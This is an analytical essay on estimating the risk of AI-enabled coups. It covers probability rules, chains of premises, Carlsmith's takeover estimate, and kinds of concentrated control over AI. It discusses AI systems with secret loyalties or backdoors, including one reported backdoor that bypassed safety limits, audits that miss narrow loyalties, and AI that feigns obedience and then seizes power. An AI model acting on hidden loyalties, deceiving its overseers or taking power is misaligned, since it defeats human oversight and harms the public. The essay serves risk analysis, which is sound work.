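# One Chain or Many Routes: How the Structure of the Argument Affects Estimates of AI-Enabled Coup Risk

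## What an AI-enabled coup is, and the probability rules needed to estimate its risk

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power, by one person or a small group, that advanced AI makes possible or much easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), an April 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do all of that work, so whoever controlled it would need other people's consent much less.

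People estimate the probability of an AI-enabled coup in two ways. One is to list a chain of premises that must all hold and multiply their probabilities. The other is to list several routes, each sufficient for a coup, and estimate the probability that at least one succeeds. The two methods can give very different answers even when their inputs look similar. Understanding why requires a precise definition of the event and a few rules of probability.

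### Who might attempt one, and with what AI

Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from leaders of frontier AI projects (the companies or government programmes that build the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. They think such a person is more likely to seek a moderate amount of power first and go on from there than to set out to take over a country. They make no claim about how many people in these positions would go that far, so anyone estimating the risk has to supply their own figure for the chance that somebody tries.

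The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. For the same amount of computation, this AI surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power: weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, cyber offence and running a state. It can also do physical work, through robots that fully replace soldiers and labourers. The number of copies matters too. One estimate is that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Dividing that by estimates of what a human brain uses, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, gives roughly a million to ten billion copies, all working around the clock. The range is wide because the figure for the brain is so uncertain, but even a million copies would be a very large staff for one person to direct.

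They argue that three circumstances would raise the risk: AI workforces openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the strongest capabilities. They think a coup could happen in a democracy or an autocracy, and with several rival AI companies, though they rate the risk as significantly higher with only one. It could also happen with AI that only pretends to obey, in which case the plotters might win for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

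### Military coups and executive coups

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup, both much older than AI. In a military coup, people inside the armed forces, most often senior officers, use force or the threat of it to replace the government abruptly. They may need few troops. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds once most of them believe it already has. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in which 60 troops deposed a president of Dahomey and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten soldiers. By the same logic, a plotter would not have to control an entire automated army.

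An executive coup, or self-coup, starts with a head of state who already holds office lawfully. They fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists, change the law to transfer powers to the executive, and remove the checks on it one by one. This process is called democratic backsliding, and it becomes an executive coup if no effective check remains. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of the full process. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it an authoritarian state. No single day marks the change, so executive coups are much harder to count than publicly announced military coups.

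Political scientists' counts of coups reflect this difficulty. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. A president who seizes extra powers does not unseat anyone, so they removed 52 such self-coups from their list of candidates. A coup led by the head of a private AI company would also fall outside the definition, because that person is not part of the state apparatus. So among the people whom Davidson and colleagues worry about most, only the military officials clearly belong to the group used to calculate the historical success rate of one in two. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, find that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians only a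 small number, so there is little historical evidence about company executives in any case.

A broader definition of a coup gives a different historical count. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois lists 1,161 coup events in the February 2026 version of its dataset. The dataset covers more years than Powell and Thyne's first count, but it also includes conspiracies that never led to an open attempt and has a label for "auto-coups". One earlier update added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

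### Which country, by when, and what counts

In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, without giving a date, and called the number "very made up". He was more worried about China and Russia, because a ruler there is already at least halfway to such a takeover, and he thought an executive coup was a very large risk "in the fullness of time". These claims concern different countries, and neither can be compared with someone else's estimate for, say, the United States before 2035.

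Coup risk depends heavily on the country, even without AI. Of the 457 coup attempts Powell and Thyne record, 169 were in Africa and 12 in Europe. A worldwide estimate covers a coup in any of nearly two hundred states, so it will be higher than an estimate for any single state. In a country that is already autocratic, it is also unclear what would count as a coup. Davidson grants that an executive coup in China might only cement the existing system.

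Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary. By this rule, the plotters who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. They still use the rule, and when they added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their running list, they gave themselves up to a week to enter its outcome. Seven days is a sensible test for a historian, but much of the concern about AI is about lasting rule. Davidson and colleagues fear a leader who stays in power indefinitely because AI systems do the work of preserving the regime.

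Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that someone in a given country attempts an AI-enabled coup by a given date, that half of such attempts would succeed for at least a week, and that 30% of those successes would lead to decades of rule. Three forecasters who agree on these numbers might still report different risks: 20% for an attempt, 10% for a coup that succeeds for at least a week, and 3% for one that leads to decades of rule.

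Forecasters should also state whether their estimate assumes that the advanced AI will exist by the date. If the chance that it will exist by then is 60%, and the chance of a coup in a world that has it is 10%, the overall chance is 6%. People quote both the 10% and the 6% as "the risk".

### "All of these" and "at least one of these"

The 10% in that last example is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. Suppose a commuter records 100 working days, and it rains on 30 of them. There is a traffic jam on 18 of the 30 wet days and on 14 of the 70 dry ones. The probability of a jam is 18 out of 30, or 60%, given rain, 20% given a dry day, and 32% over all the days together. The order matters, because the probability of rain given a jam is 18 out of 32, or about 56%.

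How often does the commuter meet both rain and a jam? On 18 days in 100, and the chain rule gets there by multiplication: 30% for rain, times 60% for a jam given rain, makes 18%. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

In a longer chain, a third condition C adds the factor P(C given A and B), and each later condition adds its probability given that all the earlier ones have happened. It is easy to use the overall figure for jams by mistake, which gives 30% × 32%, or 9.6%, about half the true answer. Since no factor can be more than 100%, adding a condition can never raise the result, and the whole chain can never be more likely than its least likely condition.

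For rain or a jam or both, one might try adding 30 and 32 to get 62 days. But that counts the 18 days with both twice. Take them away once and 44 remain:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The probability that at least one of three events happens is the sum of their probabilities, minus the probability of each pair happening together, plus the probability of all three happening together. The last term is added back because the subtraction removes it one time too many. Including another event can never lower the result, which is always at least as high as the probability of the most likely event.

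Two special cases simplify the calculations. Events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, and then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Events are mutually exclusive if they cannot both occur, and then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), because there is no overlap to subtract. People sometimes confuse the two, but mutually exclusive events are strongly dependent, because if one occurs, the probability of the other falls to zero.

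Keep the commuter's 30% for rain and 32% for jams, and change only how the two go together:

| How rain and jams go together | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Jams never happen on wet days (mutually exclusive) | 0% | 62% |
| Rain makes no difference to jams (independent) | 9.6% | 52.4% |
| Rain makes jams likelier, as in the diary | 18% | 44% |
| Every wet day has a jam | 30% | 32% |

Going down the table, the two events coincide more often, so the probability of both rises and the probability of at least one falls. If the conditions in a chain leading to a coup tend to occur together, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the risk. If several routes to a coup tend to open or close together, treating them as independent overestimates it.

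### Turning routes into a chain

We can also find the 44 days by counting the days with neither rain nor a jam and subtracting them from 100. Seventy days are dry, and 80% of those have no jam, which makes 56. The other 44 have at least one of the two. This method relies on De Morgan's rule, from elementary logic, that "at least one of these happens" is the denial of "every one of these fails to happen".

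Under this rule, "at least one route to a coup succeeds" is the opposite of "every route fails". We can therefore rewrite a disjunctive model, in which any one of several routes is enough, as a chain of conditions for staying safe. The first route must fail, the second must fail given that the first has failed, the third must fail given that both have, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these failures gives the chance of staying safe, and subtracting that from 100% gives the risk of a coup.

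The same rule applies to the period an estimate covers, with years in place of routes. Suppose a country that has not yet had a coup has a 1% chance of one each year. Its chance of avoiding a coup for ten years in a row is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. The risk over the decade is therefore about 9.6%, and over thirty years about 26%. The same forecast can give a figure of 1% or 26%, depending on the period.

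Either structure can always be rewritten as the other, so both give the same answer when the figures are consistent. A dispute between them is therefore about what a coup would require, not about arithmetic. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry from the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two models of existential risk from AI. In Joseph Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe requires six conditions together, while in Nate Soares's, any of several conditions could cause one. Real cases can mix the two structures, as when a disaster follows either from A and B together or from C alone.

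Davidson mixed a chain of steps with separate routes in a single answer. Explaining his 10% estimate for the United States, he named some developments he thought fairly likely and then perhaps two steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, not far from his estimate. He then said the number should maybe be higher, because a coup could come from an AI company or from the executive, and perhaps the two should be added. If each route had a 10% probability, the total would be 20% if they were mutually exclusive, 19% if they were independent, and 10% if they always succeeded or failed together.

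The gap widens as the list of conditions gets longer. Suppose there are six independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding. If a coup needs all six, its probability is (1/2)^6, which is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If any one is enough, a coup is avoided only when all six fail, so its probability is 63 in 64, or about 98%. If the six conditions always held or failed together, the probability would be 50% in both cases. The estimate therefore depends on whether a coup needs every condition or just one, and on how strongly the conditions are correlated.

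## Coup risk as one chain of premises

Davidson and colleagues reduce their argument to three steps. They also give a parallel argument for the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves.

| | AI-enabled coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| Step 2 | A small group controls it | It is misaligned (has goals its developers did not intend) and seeks power |
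| Step 3 | It seizes power for that group | It seizes power for itself |

Both arguments begin with the same development and end with nearly the same requirement, that AI be able to overpower a state, so anyone who doubts this has a reason to doubt both. They differ in the middle, because an AI described as power-seeking will take power if it can, while a small group in control of a powerful AI may not want to. The coup argument therefore needs the group to decide to seize power once it has control of the AI, and the three steps leave that decision out.

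*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about concentrated power in general. Showing that power is concentrated does not establish that a catastrophe will follow or that everyone else will lose power permanently. Anyone arguing for either must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, which adds premises to the argument for coup risk.

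### Carlsmith's six premises

The literature on AI takeover offers a model. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems beyond human control would cause an existential catastrophe, roughly meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could do with power over people. The table calls these systems advanced agents.

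| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
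| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not give new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had changed. Modest changes would be enough to bring the product to 10%, such as raising both of the 40% figures to 56% and leaving the other four alone.

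Even in 2021, Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection.

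His 5% covers only scenarios that centre on misaligned AI, so it is not an estimate of coup risk. He deliberately left out other scenarios, including those in which AI gives power to human actors in the wrong ways. His argument therefore doesn't cover a loyal AI that seizes a country for its leader. An argument about coups can still take the same form, with a date, a list of premises, and a conditional probability for each.

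### A finer chain for coups

A chain of this kind for coups in a particular country might run as follows:

1. By a given date, there is AI capable enough to replace the people a coup would need.
2. A small group gains control of it.
3. Someone in that group decides to try to seize power.
4. The attempt works technically.
5. Resistance fails.
6. The new rule lasts.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson gave premises similar to the first four when he explained his rough figure of 10% for the United States. He thought that very few companies would probably develop superintelligent AI, and that control over it would probably be concentrated, either in a government that used its monopoly on force to take charge or in companies whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also expected those executives to want somewhat more influence than they had.

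He was less sure that any of them would do something egregious. They might be unwilling to go that far, or the world might have put checks in place by the time it became possible. He also doubted that the scheme would work, because a company would have to keep hidden control over hundreds of different military systems while other people inspected them for flaws.

A forecaster who treats wanting more influence as equivalent to deciding to overthrow a government will greatly overestimate the probability of that decision.

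The last two conditions are also distinct, because a coup can overcome the initial resistance without its rule lasting. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that took power but later handed it back to a more democratic one, because discontent had spread through so much of society. AI that could replace uncooperative people would weaken this check. The probability that the new rule lasts therefore depends on how capable the AI at the start of the chain is, so a forecaster has to estimate the two together.

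### Testing each premise for necessity

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a coup needs every condition on the list. One can test a condition by looking for a plausible scenario in which an AI-enabled coup happens without it. If there is one, the condition is not necessary, and including it leaves part of the risk out of the estimate.

An automated military does not belong on the list, because an AI-enabled coup could happen without one. In an automated military, AI systems have replaced enough soldiers that whoever controls the systems controls significant force. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems loyal to a head of state could do a great deal inside a civilian government, through surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents, and that this could end in an executive coup. Human soldiers might still fill every post in the army. In the AXRP interview,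 Davidson describes another possibility, in which a group with exclusive access to extremely capable AI builds its own weapons outside the regular forces. He grants that this depends on the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence. The civilian government case needs no such claims and is enough on its own to exclude the automated military from the list.

The same interview describes a coup that does not require the premise "superhuman AI is developed", at least if superhuman means better than people at everything that matters for seizing power. A president insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, overcomes the objections, and then has the force to ignore any check on the office. The president doesn't need brilliant strategic advice from an AI, because the strategy is obvious. The robots only have to do a soldier's work, which is easier than outwitting every human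 strategist. The chain above therefore requires only AI that can replace the people a coup would need. A forecaster who waits until AI is superhuman in every field may start counting the risk too late.

The premise that a small group gains control of the AI is much easier to satisfy in some countries than in a democracy. Davidson thinks the leaders of China and Russia are already halfway to an executive coup, and such a leader could use that power to push through the deployment of loyal AI. The leader would still need control of the AI, so the premise is necessary, but its probability may be close to 100%. A chain with figures chosen for the United States would therefore understate the risk in Russia, even if every premise applied there. The word "gains" is also misleading, because a leader whose authority already extends to the country's AI systems has nothing new to gain. "A small group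 has control of it" is safer wording.

The premise that someone decides to attempt a coup has to cover a series of smaller decisions as well as a single one. A general who sends troops to the capital has plainly made a single decision. But an executive coup is gradual, and the head of state may never have decided to carry one out. A premise that required a single decision would therefore exclude much of the executive route.

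A coup can succeed if the people who could stop it believe that it will, so technical success here means working well enough to convince them, which is a lower standard than an engineer would use. In one tactic that Davidson takes from Singh's book, the plotters call the senior officers together and announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and nobody objects. Plotters with AI might win in a similar way if officers believed that the automated forces were on the plotters' side and did not resist, even if the systems worked less well than the officers feared.

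"Resistance fails" suggests a struggle, but many coups have been bloodless, so the premise must also cover cases in which resistance never forms. With that wording it passes the test, but only because it is nearly part of the definition of success. The last premise, that the new rule lasts, belongs in the chain only if the forecast is about lasting rule and not about holding power for the seven days that Powell and Thyne require.

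Carlsmith found similar gaps in his own argument. People might build advanced agents out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, and systems that don't meet his definition might seek power too. He therefore described his 5% as a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, though he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

### Broad premises and narrow ones

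Most of the repairs above made a premise broader, as usually happens when a premise has to survive counterexamples. "A single decision" became "one decision or many", and "works" became "works well enough". The broadest version of the control premise would be that a small group gets control of the AI somehow. That version covers every route to a coup, but its probability is very hard to estimate. An expert on company law can say something about the checks on a chief executive, and a constitutional lawyer can say something about a president's powers over the armed forces, but nobody has expertise in every way a small group might get control.

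A narrow premise has the opposite problem, because it can leave out some of the routes to a coup. Suppose the chance that the head of an AI company gains control of the decisive systems is 20%, the chance that a head of state does is 15%, and the chance that a group of military officers does is 5%. If these outcomes are mutually exclusive, the chance that one of them happens is 40%. If the remaining conditions for a coup together have a 20% chance of holding in each case, the risk of a coup is 8%. A forecaster who has been thinking about companies, and who writes the premise as "a chief executive gains control", will multiply 20% by 20% and report 4%. Each figure is defensible and the multiplication is correct, but the estimate omits half the risk, and a reader can't tell that from the result.

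Carlsmith saw the danger on both sides. Overly precise premises, he wrote, can artificially slim down the scenarios under consideration, while compressing an argument into very few premises can hide how many things have to go right for the conclusion to hold. To check his result he rewrote the six premises as three:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (35%).
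- The unsafe ones, once deployed, disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%).

The product is 4.6%, which he again reported as about 5%.

In the longer version, strong incentives and the difficulty of building safe agents have a joint probability of 80% × 40%, or 32%. The shorter version drops the incentives and gives the difficulty alone a probability of 35%. The extra three points must come from worlds where the incentives are weak but the difficulty remains, a route the longer version leaves out. Since Carlsmith gave weak incentives a 20% chance, his figures imply that the difficulty would arise in 15% of worlds with weak incentives.

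The two estimates are also slightly inconsistent. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter chain should be at least as probable as the longer one, yet its estimate is about half a percentage point lower. The difference is trivial compared with a range of 1% to 40%, but it illustrates how the wording of premises can affect people's estimates even when they are trying to be consistent. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, because he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

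Other researchers would divide the argument in yet another way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims, which it describes as closely related but not identical. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith has no separate premise for this. The review also replaces his comparison between the difficulty of building safe and unsafe agents with the simpler claim that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human ones. There is no single correct way to divide such an argument into premises, and this is also true of arguments about coup risk.

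A reasonable compromise is to use premises narrow enough to judge and to say which routes they leave out. The result should be reported as a lower bound on coup risk, or as an estimate for one route.

### What a chain is good for

A chain with carefully worded premises has advantages over a single guess at the total. One is that it shows where people disagree. If two forecasters who put the risk of a coup at 2% and 10% compare chains instead of arguing about the totals, they may find that they agree about the technology and differ only on how likely a powerful person is to attempt a coup. They can then discuss that premise on its own.

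A chain also shows which premise lowers the estimate most. Halving the probability of any premise halves the total, but a less likely premise has more room to rise. In Carlsmith's chain, raising the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe from 95% to 100% would increase the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Raising the probability that unintended power-seeking would grow into the disempowerment of humanity from 40% to 100% would increase it to nearly 13%. New evidence about a less likely premise can therefore raise the estimate most. In Davidson's reasoning about the United States, the less likely premises are the decision to do something egregious and the technical success of the attempt.

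Writing the premises in order forces people to estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. This matters a great deal for coups because plotters tend to act when they expect to succeed. Imagine 100 small groups that each control powerful AI. A coup would work for 30 of them and fail for the other 70. The groups judge their chances fairly well, so 20 of the 30 make an attempt and only 5 of the 70 do. A forecaster who multiplies the share that try, 25%, by the share for which a coup would work, 30%, gets 7.5%. The correct calculation multiplies 25% by the success rate among the groups that try, 80%, and gives 20%. Carlsmith similarly says that AI systems with a good grasp of strategy are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail.

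People do not always condition each premise properly on the earlier ones, even when the chain requires it. Carlsmith lists this among the possible biases of his method, and it is part of the objection known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

Finally, setting out the argument as a chain protects readers against being persuaded by a good story. Davidson and colleagues illustrate their argument with a story set in 2030. The US government puts all frontier AI development into a single project and gives its head, a Dr Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make all later systems secretly loyal to him too. Outside testers fail to notice. The armed forces deploy the systems, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House, and military commanders cannot countermand the order.

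The coup in the story requires at least eight conditions: the single project, the broad authority, the replacement of staff, the choice to create secret loyalties, the failure of testing, the military deployment, the order to seize power and the commanders' inability to stop it. Even if each had an 80% chance given the ones before, the probability of all eight would be about 17%. The whole story may seem likelier than that because each event makes the next one easier to believe. Davidson and colleagues offer it as an illustration and give it no probability. A low figure for this story would not mean that coups are unlikely, since a president or a general could succeed by other means even if Reeves failed at one of these points.

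## Secret loyalties, exclusive access and automated militaries: what each condition is

The coup in the Reeves story relies on open loyalty, secret loyalty, exclusive access and an automated army all at once. These are different kinds of conditions, although discussions of coup risk often list such conditions side by side as if they were alike. A forecaster who overlooks the differences will struggle to say what a probability for any of them refers to.

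### Four definitions

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or small group ahead of the law and institutions. The danger is that the systems will carry out orders that human staff would have refused. Davidson and colleagues regard such refusals as a crucial check on power throughout history.

Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work for the institution that uses it. A system that develops hidden goals of its own by accident poses a problem of AI takeover, not secret loyalty.

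Exclusive access means that a few people control AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. This advantage is relative, so it can end as soon as someone else catches up, even if the AI itself hasn't changed.

The earlier definition of an automated military leaves open who controls the systems. It could be a legislature, a general or an intruder.

| Condition | What it describes | What would end it |
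|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Whom a system serves, openly | Retraining that puts the law above the leader |
| Secret loyalty | Whom a system serves, covertly | Discovery, then repair or removal |
| Exclusive access | Who holds a capability | Rivals catching up, or the holders sharing it |
| Automated military | Where institutions use the systems | Soldiers returning to the posts |

Any of these can exist without the others. An army could automate most of its posts with AI systems that come from several suppliers and all refuse illegal orders. A company could be years ahead of its rivals and have no AI systems in any government office. None of the four is itself a coup, because someone still has to use the advantage and succeed in taking power.

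Davidson and colleagues count both kinds of loyalty and exclusive access as risk factors, and treat military automation as a setting that makes them especially dangerous. Loyal systems can do little harm to a state until institutions such as the army or the civil service depend on them. Exclusive access can be dangerous without that dependence, because the people who have it can use the AI from outside those institutions.

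The differences also affect what a forecaster has to specify. For secret loyalty, the forecaster has to name a system or group of systems, since a disloyal translation app matters less than a disloyal air defence network. For exclusive access, they have to say how large the lead is, how many people share it and how long it lasts. For an automated military, they have to say how much force counts as significant.

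### Hard cases

Suppose an AI company replaces its engineers with a model that follows the chief executive's orders, and everyone at the company knows this. The model has singular loyalty if it puts those orders above the law and the company's own rules. If it obeys the executive only within those limits, it is an obedient tool.

The distinction is less clear than it looks, though. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company whose managers reject ethical limits on such a model because they would reduce productivity, and instead have it follow any legal instruction. If no law forbids it, the model might then agree to put a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems.

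Whether a loyalty is secret also depends on who is relying on the system. Suppose the same company sells the model to a defence ministry, which believes the model will put the ministry's orders first. The loyalty is then secret from the ministry, even though the executive's employees know about it.

If a company decides a model is too dangerous for the public and gives it to fifty other organisations instead, access is restricted but not exclusive, because the fifty have the same capability. That could change if the company's leaders keep a much stronger version for themselves, or if they can withdraw the model whenever they like. In the second case, only the company controls the model, so sharing it protects against a plotter inside the company only until the plotter cuts off the partners' access.

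An army with 10,000 drones and 10,000 human operators is not an automated military, because each drone needs a person who can refuse to fly it. If one operator can direct 500 drones, the same force needs only 20 people. A plotter then has to win over very few people, even though humans still direct every drone. For coup risk, the number of people whose cooperation a force requires is therefore a better measure than whether a human is formally in charge of each weapon.

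### Singular loyalty

Davidson and colleagues do not think AI systems will be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. They expect pressure to make the systems follow the law and ethical norms, above all in government and the armed forces, where scrutiny is greatest. But they worry that leaders will get loyal systems anyway. A head of state or chief executive would want obedient systems for everyday reasons, even without planning to seize power, and already has the authority to insist on them.

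It is also hard to write down what a system should do instead. Leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires. A designer has to decide in advance whom the system should believe. A system that refuses too readily will be less useful for ordinary work. In one of their scenarios, a military in a hurry trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots would obey an illegal order in some circumstances, even though nobody decided that they should help with a coup.

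These arguments concern incentives, while the available figures on AI in government concern a precondition, how much institutions rely on AI at all. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also reports that between August 2022 and August 2023, the number of Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657 and their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion. The contracts cover intelligence analysis, logistics, cybersecurity and strategic planning.

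However, an official who uses AI every day can still refuse an order. Singular loyalty becomes dangerous when AI replaces the official entirely. Epoch AI, a research group, tested how close models were to this on some of its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Epoch's work is research, so the result is only a rough guide to when AI could run a ministry. It is still evidence that a leader could not have replaced a whole staff by November 2026, but it is little help in predicting later years, because models are improving fast.

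### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne study what they call AI integrity, meaning that nobody has secretly changed a system in ways that could compromise its behaviour. They separate attacks that merely make a model worse at its job from attacks that turn it to the attacker's purposes, and they divide the second group by sophistication:

- A model may have a systematic political bias, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. They consider this the least worrying kind, because standard tests detect it fairly easily.
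- A model may have a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. Backdoors are already feasible.
- A model may have a sophisticated secret loyalty, and scheme for its hidden master across many situations without needing a trigger.

Only the last of these would let a plotter rely on a model as they would on a human accomplice. A backdoor does what the attacker planned for when its trigger appears, while a loyal accomplice can respond to events nobody foresaw. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme in this way, but that models might soon acquire them.

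Simpler tampering has happened outside the laboratory. In 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher working alone added a backdoor to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that let users get around its safety limits. This was not a secret loyalty, because the backdoor did not make the model act on anyone's behalf.

Davidson and colleagues took a similar view in April 2025. Developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also needed so much technical work that hiding it from colleagues would have been very difficult. They expect this protection to weaken when AI does the research, because a chief executive could then have the work done without telling any human.

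Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside auditors often miss narrow secret loyalties, which affect a model's behaviour only in particular circumstances.

A clean audit is therefore only weak evidence that a model is loyal. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models have a secret loyalty, and that an audit catches 30% of those and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 50 would be disloyal, and 35 of those would pass the audit along with the 950 loyal ones. A model that passes would then have a 35 in 985 chance of being disloyal, or about 3.6%, down from 5%. If the audit caught 90% of disloyal models, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. For the same reason, the lack of any known case of a secretly loyal model in a government or an army is weak evidence that none exists, although it is stronger evidence for the period when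 models weren't capable of sophisticated loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne describe three defences besides auditing the finished model: securing the computers and accounts used in development, checking the training data and its origins, and monitoring the model in use to block harmful behaviour even if its cause is unknown. They recommend using all four together, since each may catch what another has missed. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will get the necessary work funded.

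How much these defences lower the risk depends on who the attacker is. Foreign spies would have to get past the company's security staff, data checks and auditors, but its chief executive employs most of the people who do this work and can reassign them. Banerjee and Aarne consider a range of attackers, including foreign states, insiders and terrorists, while Davidson and colleagues think executives of AI companies are the most likely source of a secret loyalty. Because a defence can do a great deal against espionage but much less against these executives, Davidson and colleagues want both security that is robust against senior executives and testing of the models by several independent groups.

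### Exclusive access, and the case of Claude Mythos

Access can become concentrated if one AI project pulls far ahead of the others, or if a few people inside a project get capabilities their colleagues lack. Davidson and colleagues expect both. Rising costs could reduce the number of projects, a government could merge them, and the first project to automate AI research could leave the rest behind. Within a project, a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the strongest models, and the researchers who once needed those models for their own work might no longer be there.

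In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing to give it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws first. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. It wrote that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

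The case matters for coup risk because cyber offence could help someone seize power. An attack on important computer systems used to require a team of specialists. If a model can do most of their work, a smaller group can cause the same disruption, and a smaller group is easier to recruit and to keep secret. A few well-timed failures in communications or power supply could help plotters when the government was already in trouble. Glasswing also left one private company to decide which organisations could prepare themselves, and no public body had set the criteria.

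There are several reasons to doubt that this was a step towards a coup. A group that can cut off a capital's telephones still needs people or machines to govern the city. Hacking an army's autonomous weapons would be a more direct route, but it requires an army that has them in large numbers, and Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough. Glasswing also gave defenders a head start. More than fifty outside organisations had the model, including Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic, so access was restricted but not exclusive by the definition above.

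The restriction was also fairly short, at least for most uses. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that pass requests about certain subjects, including cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), pointed out that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier.

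But the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which had caused the concern, stayed with the partners. The public got a model that was excellent at other things. That was still the arrangement in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. A forecaster judging whether access is exclusive therefore has to ask about a particular capability, because the release date of the model with the most similar name can be misleading.

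#### Who can take access away

Three days after the June release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. The order unintentionally showed the difference between having access to a model and controlling it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

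For two weeks, Anthropic's American employees could lawfully use two of the strongest models in the world while no customer could. This was probably the closest anyone had come to exclusive access by the end of 2026. It still falls well short of the definition, which requires that only a few people have access and that it gives them a large advantage. Anthropic's American staff is a large group, and other companies had strong models of their own.

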